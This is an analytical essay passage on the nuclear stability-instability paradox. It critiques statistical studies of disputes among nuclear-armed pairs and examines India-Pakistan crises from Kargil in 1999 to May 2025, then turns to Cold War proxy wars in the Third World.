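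Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state had nuclear weapons. They attribute this to states taking on wider interests after they acquire the bomb, and doubt that states use the bomb as a shield to attack conventionally stronger opponents. But Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that their evidence that nuclear weapons embolden states depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them.

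Pooling is also a problem for Rauchhaus. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that most pairs of states are like Tanzania and Turkey, with no prospect of a war or a nuclear standoff. In their data, 99.5 per cent of dyad-years passed without any dispute. Almost any pair of major military powers would seem prone to disputes by comparison, with or without nuclear weapons.

Conflict is also spread very unevenly among the nuclear-armed pairs. Of the 44 pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 had no disputes at all. On their scale of severity, India and Pakistan account for more than a quarter of all conflict among nuclear-armed pairs, but for less than 2 per cent of the dyad-years (each pair counted once per year). An average across nuclear-armed pairs therefore mostly reflects a few rivalries.

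Bailo and Goldsmith tried to construct a fairer comparison. For each of three rivalries, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose record of conflict resembled the real pair's before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They compared the real and artificial pairs in later years. The artificial pair for India and Pakistan, for example, was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and the rest two Latin American pairs.

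Only India and Pakistan fitted the paradox. Conflict between them rose clearly above that of the artificial pair used for comparison after 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear power by the study's dating. China and India showed no such rise after 1988, and conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than the artificial pair's.

The increase for India and Pakistan partly reflects how the study scores conflict. Any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths gets the highest score for fatalities, so the 1999 Kargil war gets the same fatality score as the deadlier wars of 1965 and 1971. The study also averages conflict over five years, which raises the score for 1999 because more disputes had occurred in the years just before it. The increase is therefore evidence that conflict became more persistent, but not that it became deadlier.

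The North Korean result is weak evidence against Snyder. It rests on four years of data, and North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was small. Bailo and Goldsmith acknowledge that until 2013 the country had not convincingly demonstrated a warhead that a missile could carry. They tested what happens when a second state gets the bomb, but North Korea in 2006 was far from mutual vulnerability with the United States.

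Evidence from crises gives another reason to distinguish the effects of nuclear weapons from those of the disputes around them. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) covers all international crises from 1945 to 2000. It finds that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, but that having nuclear weapons made little difference to how often crises occurred. States that were still developing nuclear weapons had more crises, perhaps because states in trouble seek the bomb or because their rivals try to stop them from getting it. Either way, some of the conflict began before these states had nuclear weapons.

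### Stable and unstable nuclear pairs

Kroenig and Trager made the comparison needed to assess Snyder's argument. They tested their model's prediction on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, which gave 624 dyad-years, 46 of which included a dispute. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland by bomber, land-based missile or submarine.

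| | Dyad-years | Dyad-years with a dispute | Share with a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable pairs | 306 | 32 | 10% |
| Unstable pairs | 318 | 14 | 4% |

Disputes were about 2.4 times as common in stable pairs. A standard test gives a probability of 0.004 that a gap this large would appear by chance. But the test treats each year for each pair as independent, and rivals that have a dispute one year often have another the next.

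Kroenig and Trager therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for repeated observations of the same pair and the time since its last dispute. The model also included distance, trade, democracy and the two states' relative capabilities. Stable pairs still had more disputes, and the result held when each of these factors was dropped in turn.

But their usual correction for repeated observations works best with many separate pairs, and the nine nuclear-armed states in the data can form at most 36 pairs. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) found this kind of small-sample problem in a different study by Kroenig, on who wins nuclear crises. After correcting for it and for coding errors, they judged his conclusion overconfident. The stability result could have the same weakness.

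### Where the 952 per cent comes from

Kroenig and Trager estimate that changing a pair of states from unstable to stable increases the yearly probability of a dispute by 952 per cent, from about one in 2,000 to one in 200. They calculated this with a statistical model, setting every characteristic of the pair except stability to its average.

This average pair is much more peaceful than the real ones. If every unstable dyad-year had carried a risk of 0.0005, all 318 together would have produced about 0.16 disputes, but they produced 14. Most of these disputes came from pairs that had less trade or more recent fighting than the average pair, or some other source of trouble.

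The percentage also depends heavily on the starting point. Stability adds 1.053 to a pair's score, which would raise a 20 per cent yearly chance of a dispute to about 58 per cent. That would be a large effect, but roughly a tripling rather than a tenfold rise.

The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from less than one in a billion to 0.004 for the unstable pair and from less than one in a million to 0.034 for the stable pair. These ranges are wide and overlap heavily, so the data cannot establish precisely how dangerous either kind of pair is, and the 952 per cent should not be read as a measured quantity.

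Stability could still have made a difference despite the overlap, because much of the uncertainty is about how dispute-prone the average pair is, which affects both estimates together. The model estimates the difference between them more precisely. The added 1.053 is more than three times its standard error of 0.321. If the model is right, this is good evidence that stable pairs have more disputes, though not of how many more.

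### Did the quarrels come first?

Kroenig and Trager checked in two ways whether rivals had built secure forces because they were already quarrelling. A factor that affected nuclear forces but not conflict would have allowed a stronger test, but they had failed to find one.

One check used the power of the two states to predict which pairs would become stable, and added that prediction to the model. The prediction had no significant effect of its own, and the stability effect fell only from 1.053 to 1.043. This is some evidence that powerful states' general tendency to acquire long-range weapons does not explain the result. But the prediction was based on power alone, so the check cannot rule out that mutual hostility produced both the weapons and the disputes.

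The same check shows that the headline percentage is not very reliable. The estimated increase in the probability of a dispute fell from 952 per cent to roughly 400, even though the underlying effect was almost identical.

They also repeated the analysis without two pairs whose nuclear forces had developed largely in response to each other: the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. The effect fell from 1.053 to 0.317 but remained statistically significant. Their table still lists 624 dyad-years for this smaller sample, which must be a mistake, since dropping the superpowers alone would remove more than forty.

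The famous rivalries therefore don't explain the whole result, but the effect is much smaller without them, which suggests that they contribute a lot to it. Other hostile pairs, including China and the Soviet Union, remain in the sample, and their disputes could also have encouraged them to build weapons that could reach each other. The check also excludes the rivalry between the superpowers, which Snyder was writing about.

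### What counts as stable?

Kroenig and Trager count the superpowers as stable from 1956, the year they say the Soviet Union became able to reach the United States. In 1958, Wohlstetter set a much stricter standard, the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first strike. By that standard, some of the years that Kroenig and Trager count as stable should not be counted that way.

A state with intercontinental bombers and missile submarines usually also has fleets and bases abroad, so it meets other powers in more places. Two such states might have more disputes even if neither felt protected by a nuclear stalemate. The model includes the balance of capabilities within a pair, but that balance doesn't distinguish two global powers from two equally matched regional ones.

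Kroenig and Trager list Israel as unable to reach any other nuclear-armed state, so Britain and Israel count as an unstable pair. The two had no disputes in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, but their friendly relations explain this better than fear of a first strike does. Some stable pairs are friendly too, such as the United States and Britain from 1955, so friendly relations bias the comparison in both directions. The model leaves out alliances, which might have helped separate friends from rivals.

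Kroenig and Trager also tried stricter measures of stability. Under one, a pair is stable only if each state can reach the other and neither has 75 per cent or more of their combined warheads. Under the other, pairs are graded from 0 to 5, with the top grade for pairs in which each state has at least 10,000 warheads and three reliable ways to deliver them. Disputes were more common in stable pairs by both measures, so the main result is less likely to depend on one odd definition.

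The measures can still give different results for important cases. In 1962 the United States had far more than three-quarters of the superpowers' combined warheads, so the Cuban missile crisis occurred in a stable pair by the main definition but an unstable one by the warhead ratio. Only the superpowers ever reached the top grade on the 0-to-5 scale, which makes high scores hard to separate from the other unusual features of their rivalry.

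*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* questions whether warhead counts measure nuclear capability well, and whether governments know the true balance. Snyder's argument depends on what leaders believe about a first strike, so a study that counts warheads accurately can still put a pair of rivals in the wrong group if their leaders misjudge the other side's arsenal.

### What counts as a conflict?

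Kroenig and Trager record only whether a pair had a dispute in a given year, so a threat counts as much as a war. Their result could mean that secure rivals fight more, or that they threaten each other more without going on to fight. Snyder's prediction was about starting wars, so this measure cannot test it.

The labels used to sort disputes by type don't form a neat scale of danger. Bailo and Goldsmith note that a "threat" can be a threat to use nuclear weapons, a "show" of force can be a major mobilisation, and a "use" of force can be a minor clash. They therefore combine all three into one level below war and use battle deaths to help measure severity.

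Data on conflict between two rivals can even omit deaths when the victims are from a third country. In 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* during joint exercises with the United States, killing 46 of its crew. North Korea was almost certainly responsible. The data on North Korea and the United States record the sinking as a North Korean use of force and an American show of force, but count no deaths from it because the dead were South Korean.

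The problem is larger for wars that a state only sponsors. Foreign governments have supported roughly half of all rebel groups. When the United States armed the Afghan guerrillas, it did not itself threaten or use force against the Soviet army, so the shipments alone would not count as a dispute between the superpowers.

In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict. They expanded existing datasets to record how directly states fought as well as how intensely, and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode with both researchers, describes the forms it can take: proxy warfare, training and equipping foreign forces, covert action and cyber operations.

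Atwell and Logan's finding is the most relevant statistical evidence so far for the claim that deterrence leads rivals to compete through other people's wars. It would also explain why Bell and Miller found no increase in ordinary disputes even though nuclear-armed rivals were still fighting each other through third parties. But Atwell and Logan compare pairs with and without nuclear weapons, not pairs in which deterrence is secure with pairs in which it isn't. Nuclear-armed states are also more likely than most to have money, weapons and interests to pursue abroad, and some would sponsor foreign fighters even without nuclear weapons.

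The statistics give the paradox limited support. Disputes were more common among nuclear-armed pairs that could reach each other, and indirect conflict was more common among nuclear-armed pairs than among others. Neither result shows that secure second-strike forces caused the difference, and there is no reliable estimate of its size. A more direct test would compare indirect conflict between the same two rivals before and after both acquired such forces, but very few pairs of rivals have made that change.

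## Why do India and Pakistan keep fighting below full-scale war?

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, when British India split into the two countries. Each claims the whole region and holds part of it, and a military boundary called the Line of Control separates the two parts. By the late 1980s, both could probably have assembled nuclear weapons quickly, and both tested them in May 1998. They have fought several times since, but never in a full-scale war.

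The fighting between India and Pakistan looks like Snyder's paradox, except that the challenger seems to be the side with the weaker conventional forces. In Snyder's argument, the stronger side is the one free to start a limited conflict. In South Asia that side is India, which Kapur thought would accept the Line of Control as a permanent border. Pakistan wants to change the line, and in 2005 Kapur held it responsible for most of the recent attacks across it.

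### Kapur's reversal

Kapur begins with the military balance. When he wrote, India had about twice as many combat aircraft as Pakistan and 1.7 times as many main battle tanks, but in peacetime its army was spread across a large country. Pakistan could therefore hold its own near the border for the first few weeks of a war. After about six weeks India could have 28 divisions facing Pakistan's 21, and over several months it could win decisively.

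If both governments were sure that a full-scale war would stay conventional, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would do little to protect it. India could answer a raid with an invasion, so Pakistan would be foolish to sponsor the raid. But if an invasion might well end in nuclear war, India has a strong reason not to invade. Pakistan can then support guerrillas in Indian-held Kashmir, or seize a few mountain posts, without facing the full strength of the Indian army.

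Kapur thinks the nuclear danger also helps Pakistan diplomatically. Foreign governments might ignore a small border conflict, but they are likely to step in if it could turn nuclear. Pakistan has long wanted outside mediation over Kashmir, and India has always refused it.

The raid itself must carry little risk of nuclear war, because Pakistan doesn't want one either. Suppose that Ardia now has a weaker army than Belmar. Ending Ardia's raids by invading is worth 10 to Belmar, each raid is worth 1 to Ardia, and nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 for either country. Belmar will invade only if it thinks the chance that invading leads to nuclear war is below about 1 per cent. Ardia will raid only if it thinks the chance that a raid leads to nuclear war is below about 0.1 per cent.

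Raiding therefore makes sense for Ardia if an invasion has a 5 per cent chance of turning nuclear and a raid has a 0.01 per cent chance. If better safeguards reduced the risk from an invasion to 0.5 per cent, Belmar would be willing to invade, and Ardia would have to stop raiding. If the risk from a raid rose to 1 per cent, Ardia would stop out of fear of nuclear war. Kapur likewise says nuclear danger encourages limited attacks only up to a point.

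Kapur calls this danger strategic instability, but it is escalation risk, so his disagreement with Snyder is partly about terminology and partly about policy. NATO raised the risk of escalation to discourage a Soviet attack, whereas Kapur expects the same policy in South Asia to encourage Pakistani attacks.

Kapur's best evidence comes from Pakistanis who held office. Benazir Bhutto was prime minister in 1989, when the insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir was beginning. She told him in 2004 that top army officers were convinced India could not resort to conventional war "because we had nuclear deterrence." Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, told him that a conventional conflict could always get out of hand and that this had deterred India.

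Neither witness was neutral. Bhutto was recalling events from fifteen years earlier and had often been at odds with the army, while Jilani had an interest in making Pakistan's deterrent sound effective. But both described the calculation on which Kapur's argument depends, and such direct testimony about what leaders expected from their nuclear weapons is rare.

### Kurita's weaker challenger

Kurita argues that Pakistan's nuclear threat can be believable even though India could destroy Pakistan in return, because a government about to lose its country in a conventional war has much less to lose. Using a nuclear weapon could then be rational even if retaliation was certain. A weak army makes the threat more believable because a conventional war would bring the country to that point sooner.

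Pakistan's nuclear threat doesn't cover everything India might do, because nobody would expect Pakistan to risk its own destruction after India had answered one raid with another. Kurita therefore expects weaker challengers, among which he counts Pakistan, Russia and North Korea, to stay mostly at the sub-conventional level. There they can use proxies and irregular fighters, or probe the front line in small numbers, and survive a proportionate reply.

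This part of the model relies on Schelling's idea that enemies can limit a war without negotiating only if they stop at a line both can recognise. Both can recognise "no regular soldiers" as such a line, but not "no more than ten battalions". Kurita thinks that once two armies are openly fighting, there may be no obvious place to stop short of all-out conventional war, which the weaker side would lose.

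Kurita describes a spiral of limited options that begins when the stronger side looks for conventional attacks too small to provoke nuclear retaliation. The weaker side may respond by acquiring short-range nuclear weapons, so that even a small attack looks dangerous. Each side is likely to see the other's precautions as preparations for aggression.

The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes Cold Start, an Indian doctrine of quickly capturing some territory and using it to extract concessions. Pakistan has a short-range nuclear missile called Nasr, which the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* presents as part of a policy of deterring India at every level of conflict.

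Kapur and Kurita also suggest different ways to reduce the raids. Kapur wants arms control and confidence-building measures to make nuclear escalation less likely, as well as diplomacy over the territory. Kurita suggests that the stronger side could develop damaging sub-conventional replies, which the weaker side cannot easily deter. He judges success by whether attacks become rarer or milder, since stopping them altogether is probably unrealistic.

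### Is South Asia so different from Cold War Europe?

The opposing view is that South Asia resembles Cold War Europe and that Snyder's paradox explains both. Kapur's contrast between the two depends on Soviet superiority in conventional forces, which is disputed. The Soviet Union also made challenges in places where it was weak. In 1962 it secretly placed missiles in Cuba, where American conventional forces were far superior, much as Pakistan secretly moved soldiers into Kargil in 1999.

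Kapur expects nuclear danger to encourage a weaker challenger, but his critics expect leaders to stop challenging the status quo after they have personally feared that nuclear war was imminent. Khrushchev became more cautious after the Cuban missile crisis, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have done so after the long standoff with India in 2002.

Both accounts can be right, since the risk of escalation that encourages a general planning a raid may later frighten a president in a crisis. The two sides may also have different levels of risk in mind. Neither says how likely escalation must be for the risk to count as "low" or "serious", so each can fit its account to almost any crisis that stayed limited.

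In 2008, Kapur had a related argument with Šumit Ganguly, who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 from becoming full-scale wars. Kapur replied that nuclear weapons had encouraged the Pakistani behaviour that caused those crises. These claims are compatible, because nuclear weapons could make crises more frequent while keeping them smaller. It is hard to tell whether they made South Asia safer overall, because nobody can count the large wars that never happened and compare them with the extra small conflicts.

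### Kargil and the 2001–02 mobilisation

Five crises give these arguments a rough test.

| Crisis | Trigger | How far India's forces went | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani soldiers occupied posts across the Line of Control | Stayed on India's side of the line | Pakistan withdrew under an American-brokered arrangement |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament | Massed at the border but did not cross | India began to withdraw after ten months |
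| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Raided just across the line | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 paramilitaries at Pulwama | Bombed undisputed Pakistani territory | Pakistan retaliated, then returned a captured pilot |
| May 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam | Struck targets across much of Pakistan | The two armies agreed a ceasefire after American involvement |

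At Kargil, Pakistani troops occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten Indian supply routes. Pakistan's government said the troops were local fighters. India increased its force there from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 and attacked uphill, mostly above 15,000 feet. More than 1,000 people died.

India could have attacked Pakistan somewhere easier, as it did in 1965 after Pakistan attacked Kashmir. This time it ruled out full-scale war and accepted heavy casualties in uphill assaults. Kapur attributes this restraint at least partly to fear of a Pakistani nuclear response, and the contrast with 1965 is the strongest evidence for his argument in any of the crises.

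Pakistani leaders, however, had wrongly expected foreign governments to help them. The nuclear danger did attract international attention, as Kapur's argument predicts, but the United States arranged a Pakistani withdrawal. President Clinton offered only to take a personal interest in efforts to settle the Kashmir dispute. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers and became diplomatically isolated, and a military coup followed in October.

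Kargil fits Kurita's model less well. The soldiers' disguise suggests that Pakistan wanted the operation to look sub-conventional, but India responded with its regular army and air force. Kurita writes that the two countries have fought no conventional war since becoming nuclear powers, whereas Kapur counts Kargil as a war because of the number of deaths. A researcher testing Kurita's prediction would first have to decide whether Kargil was a conventional war, since it is the main case that might contradict the prediction.

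India learned from Kargil that it could fight a limited war too. V. P. Malik, the army chief during the conflict, told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way." Indian leaders increasingly thought Pakistan was exaggerating its readiness to use nuclear weapons, since India would survive a nuclear exchange and Pakistan might not. After gunmen attacked the Parliament in December 2001, India massed about 500,000 troops and threatened a limited war. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men, close militant camps and stop fighters from crossing into Kashmir.

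In January 2002 Musharraf banned two militant groups and promised that nobody would use Pakistani territory to launch terrorism in Kashmir. The flow of militants fell but was rising again by midyear. In May gunmen killed 32 people at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, most of them soldiers' relatives. Pakistan never handed over the twenty men India had demanded, yet India began to withdraw its troops in October without attacking.

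Nuclear risk was only one of India's reasons for holding back. India had also lost the advantage of surprise, a conventional war would have been expensive, and the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The crisis therefore shows that India did not believe all-out war was safe, but it does not show that nuclear weapons alone prevented one.

Pakistan then became more restrained, and a ceasefire along the Line of Control followed. Kapur notes that this happened after India had grown more confident that it could fight without nuclear escalation, which is the reverse of what Snyder's paradox predicts. But he also lists other possible reasons, including international pressure, India's willingness to negotiate and the scandal over nuclear technology sold abroad by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The calm is equally consistent with the view that the crisis had frightened Musharraf.

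### The strikes of 2016 and 2019

India did not respond with military strikes after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai in November 2008 and killed more than 160 people. After the Uri attack in September 2016, it sent soldiers across the Line of Control to raid what it called militant launch pads, and then publicised the raids. Pakistan said that Indian troops had only fired across the line. Because it denied the raids, Pakistan did not have to retaliate, so the crisis ended without further escalation.

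In February 2019 India went further and bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory outside Kashmir. Pakistan could not easily deny an air raid there. The next day its aircraft bombed open ground near Indian military positions in Kashmir. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. It released him two days later, which gave both governments a way to stop fighting.

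These episodes support Kurita's prediction that the stronger side will look for attacks too small to provoke nuclear retaliation. The 2019 clash is some evidence against his warning that conventional fighting is hard to contain, because the two air forces fought and then stopped. But each side had carried out only one round of strikes, and neither had sent an army into the other's territory.

### May 2025

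On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. A little-known group called The Resistance Front claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the group, but most foreign governments were willing to accept the accusation because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

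Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it said militants used. Five were in Pakistan-held Kashmir and four were in Punjab, Pakistan's political heartland. Two of the four, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in Punjab than anything India had attacked since the 1971 war. India used cruise missiles, glide bombs, drones and precision artillery, but it did not hit Pakistani military targets that day.

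Pakistan's air force engaged the Indian aircraft within hours. Pakistan said it had shot down six jets, while India gave no figure at the time. The Stimson Center found evidence for up to four.

The two countries then attacked each other with drones, which neither had done on this scale before. Pakistan also fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. Arif, who writes from an aerospace institute in Islamabad, says in *Escalation and Restraint* that Pakistan struck 26 Indian sites in a proportionate response. The Stimson Center found almost no visible damage to Indian military facilities after the first day, though Indian officials acknowledged some damage at four sites.

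By 10 May India was hitting major Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, close to a military headquarters in Rawalpindi. American officials reportedly worried that Pakistan would mistake this for an attack on its nuclear command and pressed harder to end the fighting. That evening the two countries announced a ceasefire, which their directors general of military operations had agreed to over a hotline. Pakistan acknowledged American mediation, but India insists that its disputes with Pakistan are bilateral.

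Pakistan said the strikes of 7 May killed 40 civilians, including 7 women and 15 children, after earlier giving a count of 31. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. The Stimson Center doubts that many militants were at the sites, because Pakistan had expected an attack and had reportedly reduced the number of people at likely targets. It estimates that the whole conflict killed fewer than 200 people across both sides.

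McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, drew on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. She found that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation, which made them more willing to take conventional risks. This is close to Snyder's mechanism. But the interviewees knew that the crisis had ended without disaster, which may have made it look more controllable than it seemed on the night of the air base strikes.

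Her finding does not refute Kapur, who had reported similar confidence among Indian leaders twenty years earlier. India seems to have judged that an invasion could turn nuclear but a few days of missile strikes would not. Pakistan's nuclear weapons could therefore still protect it from invasion, but much less from missile strikes. If Pakistan did back the Pahalgam attack, it was relying on nuclear weapons that protected it less than they once had.

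### Did Pakistan need the bomb to fight this way?

Pakistan had used irregular fighters in Kashmir long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1947 it backed tribal fighters who invaded the region, and in 1965 it sent infiltrators to start an uprising there. Kurita notes that some scholars therefore doubt whether the paradox helps to explain Pakistan's behaviour. A country with a weaker army and a strong claim to a neighbour's territory has good reason to use irregulars whether or not either country has nuclear weapons.

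The timing of the later insurgency also does not establish that nuclear weapons caused it. The insurgency began in the late 1980s, when Pakistan was acquiring a usable nuclear capability, and Bhutto linked the two. But Kapur himself traces the revolt to decades of Indian misrule, including rigged elections and the arrest of elected officials, and says Kashmiris were already discontented when Pakistan began its support. The rise in conflict after 1990 that Bailo and Goldsmith measured could therefore be due as much to the revolt as to nuclear weapons.

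Nuclear weapons cannot explain why Pakistan began using proxy fighters in 1947, but they may help explain India's responses since then. In 1965 India answered infiltration and an attack in Kashmir by invading Pakistan across the international border. It has not done so since the late 1980s, despite the Kargil conflict, an attack on its Parliament and the killings in Mumbai. Nuclear weapons may therefore have made proxy war safer for Pakistan to continue.

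Even that conclusion depends on a few decisions that had several causes. Pakistan fought at Kargil partly because its army overestimated what it could gain there, and Kapur accepts that the army's habits and biases contributed to other poor decisions. He argues only that Pakistan's strategic position would have made a good deal of limited conflict likely anyway.

### A stable ceiling or an eroding one?

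Each Indian response since 2016 has reached further into Pakistan than the last. The optimistic interpretation is that the limit on escalation is fixed and the rivals are testing how far they can go below it. An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point just after the May 2025 ceasefire argues that nuclear-armed states keep their nuclear threats for vital interests and fight over lesser ones with conventional weapons. Once the fighting has shown who would probably win, both sides have a reason to stop. The article describes it as reassuring that neither country felt the need for nuclear threats in that conflict.

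*Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) takes the pessimistic view, describing the four days of fighting in 2025 as a significant expansion of conventional conflict below the nuclear threshold. The Stimson Center also expects later crises to be more severe. A government that bombed air bases last time may look weak if it does less next time. Both governments also declared victory, so neither has much reason to think it went too far. Arif warns that the next conflict could start at a higher level or last longer.

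Whether the fighting is escalating depends on the measure. India has struck deeper into Pakistan and with more powerful weapons over time, but the 1999 Kargil war killed at least five times as many people as the fighting of May 2025. India also launched no strike after the 2008 Mumbai attack, one of the deadliest it has suffered. Three strikes are too few to show how a fourth would end.

India and Pakistan still observe some limits that both can recognise. In 2025, neither sent ground forces deep into the other's territory, and the Stimson Center found no evidence that either side's piloted aircraft had entered the other's airspace. Both have also kept their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Schelling expected limits of this kind to hold, and they help explain how a conventional exchange could stop short of all-out war.

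The strikes also brought the two countries closer to the other main danger, a nuclear war started by mistake. Some Indian and Pakistani missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and they arrive within minutes. India meant its strike on the Nur Khan air base as conventional, but Pakistan could have seen it as a threat to its nuclear command. Even if both governments still want to avoid nuclear war, the fighting below that level may leave them less room for error.

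American help may also make both sides bolder. If each expects Washington to intervene before a crisis gets out of hand, each can risk going further before stopping. Kapur thought the prospect of foreign intervention encouraged Pakistan, and it could now encourage India too, even though India publicly rejects mediation. The limits on fighting would then depend partly on how quickly a third country's officials respond.

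Events in 2026 leave the question open. *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that an unofficial back channel between the two countries had reopened by June, although trade remained stalled. India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers, the day after the Pahalgam attack. In July India still rejected the treaty's existing terms, according to *Indus Waters Treaty won't work in present form as Pakistan backs terror* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In August *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (Outlook India, 2026) described an Indian policy that stressed deterrence and left less room for talks.

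Also in July, Indian soldiers fought for about two hours along the Line of Control in Rajouri district. Kunitsyna (2026), citing the Indian channel NDTV, reported that the soldiers had stopped militants from crossing and that the clash was the first major breach of the ceasefire since May 2025. On 16 November, soldiers in neighbouring Poonch fired after noticing suspicious movement (IANS, *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch*, 2026). These incidents were far smaller than the fighting of 2025, but larger crises have begun with a single militant attack, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the limit on escalation has stabilised.

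There is stronger evidence that the range of conventional action has widened than that the nuclear threshold has fallen. India has found ways to punish Pakistan that neither country treated as a reason to use nuclear weapons. It does not know how much further it could go before the conflict turned nuclear, and it could find out only by causing that to happen.

### The cost to Kashmiri civilians

The conflict is displaced mainly to lower levels of violence rather than to a periphery, because both countries regard Kashmir as their own. Even so, people in Kashmir bear a disproportionate share of the fighting. Seven of India's nine targets on 7 May 2025 were in or near Kashmir, and the shelling that followed along the Line of Control was a major source of casualties on both sides, though the missile strikes on distant cities attracted more attention.

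Between crises, Kashmiris live with an insurgency and the campaign against it. According to Kapur, Pakistan has trained and armed fighters and secretly sent them into the region, though it long claimed to give only moral and political support. Human rights groups and others have widely condemned India for systematically abusing Kashmiris while suppressing the revolt. In August 2019, India ended the region's semi-autonomous status. It then introduced new residency rules, which, according to the Belfer Center, Kashmiris see as an attempt to change the region's population.

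Crises between India and Pakistan account for only part of the harm. India's home ministry counted 4,522 militant incidents in Jammu and Kashmir in 2001 and 4,038 in 2002, or about eleven a day in the second year. The two armies faced each other for months in 2002 but did not go to war.

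## Did superpower deterrence push war onto the Third World?

India and Pakistan mostly fight over land that each regards as its own, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union armed, financed or joined wars in countries that neither claimed, such as Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. According to the outward version of the paradox, this happened because deterrence had made Europe too dangerous to fight over, so the superpowers took their rivalry to Asia, Africa and Latin America.

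People who say that deterrence pushed war onto the Third World may mean only that the superpowers felt safe enough to intervene in poor countries, because a war there seemed unlikely to reach their own cities. Or they may mean that deterrence made the superpowers intervene more, so that Angolans and Afghans suffered wars they would otherwise have escaped. The word "push" implies the second claim, which is much harder to show than the first.

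### Peace in Europe and war elsewhere

Robert Litwak, a security scholar and former National Security Council staff member, summarised the claim for a Stanford University talk in October 2026. According to CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), he holds that the stable nuclear balance "deflected superpower competition to areas of peripheral interest" in the Third World and also made arms control possible.

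The political scientist Mohammed Ayoob had made a fuller argument as the Cold War was ending. In *The Security Problematic of the Third World*, Ayoob (1991) argues that after 1945 nuclear deterrence froze the division of Europe, while decolonization created a large group of new states without firm allies. The superpowers could gain little in Europe without risking catastrophe, so Cold War energies "frustrated in Europe" went into competing for the uncommitted states.

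Ayoob thinks the superpowers competed so freely in the Third World because they had little at stake there. Their European allies' security was almost inseparable from their own, but they protected their allies elsewhere much less. Pakistan, for example, lost its eastern half in 1971 even though it was aligned with the United States. Extended deterrence covered Western Europe and Japan far better than most of Asia or Africa. Ayoob concludes that "systemic security has therefore often contributed to insecurity in the Third World."

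Kenneth Waltz disagreed about the stakes, arguing in his late Cold War essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that a world with only two great powers has no peripheries, because each treats the other's gain anywhere as its own loss. He wrote that in 1938 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain could describe Czechoslovakia as a faraway country about which his people knew nothing. President Truman could not say the same of Korea in 1950, because an advance by the Soviet side there immediately concerned the United States.

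On Waltz's account, the superpowers would have competed in Korea even without nuclear weapons, simply because there were two of them. But he thought the weapons had changed where wars happened. They had "banished war from the center of international politics", and fighting had increasingly become "the privilege of poor and weak states". He considered this a good trade. Overreaction by two watchful superpowers would at worst waste money and perhaps cause some limited wars, he wrote, while miscalculation among several great powers could lead to a world war. Koreans might have disagreed, since they lost about a tenth of their population in one of those limited wars.

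Ayoob and Waltz can both be right about Korea or Angola. A superpower may care about a country mainly because its rival might gain there, and still not care enough to risk its own cities. They disagree, though, about what made the rivalry global. If competition between two powers was enough, the rivalry should have reached Asia before the superpowers could destroy each other. If deterrence was responsible, intervention should have grown as each superpower became vulnerable to the other.

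### Before and after nuclear parity

The Nation's *In the Cold War's Bloodlands*, a review of historian Paul Chamberlin's book *The Cold War's Killing Fields*, uses two communist blockades from 1948 to contrast the Cold War in Europe with the Cold War in Asia. In Berlin, Stalin closed the roads to the western sectors. American and British aircraft flew in supplies for eleven months until he reopened them, and nobody fired a shot. In Changchun, in north-eastern China, Mao Zedong's army starved out a Nationalist garrison and the civilians trapped with it, and between 120,000 and 200,000 people died.

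The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, so mutual vulnerability cannot explain the contrast between Berlin and Changchun. The American nuclear monopoly may have helped restrain Stalin in Berlin. But Changchun was a battle between two Chinese armies in a civil war that would have happened whatever the balance in Europe.

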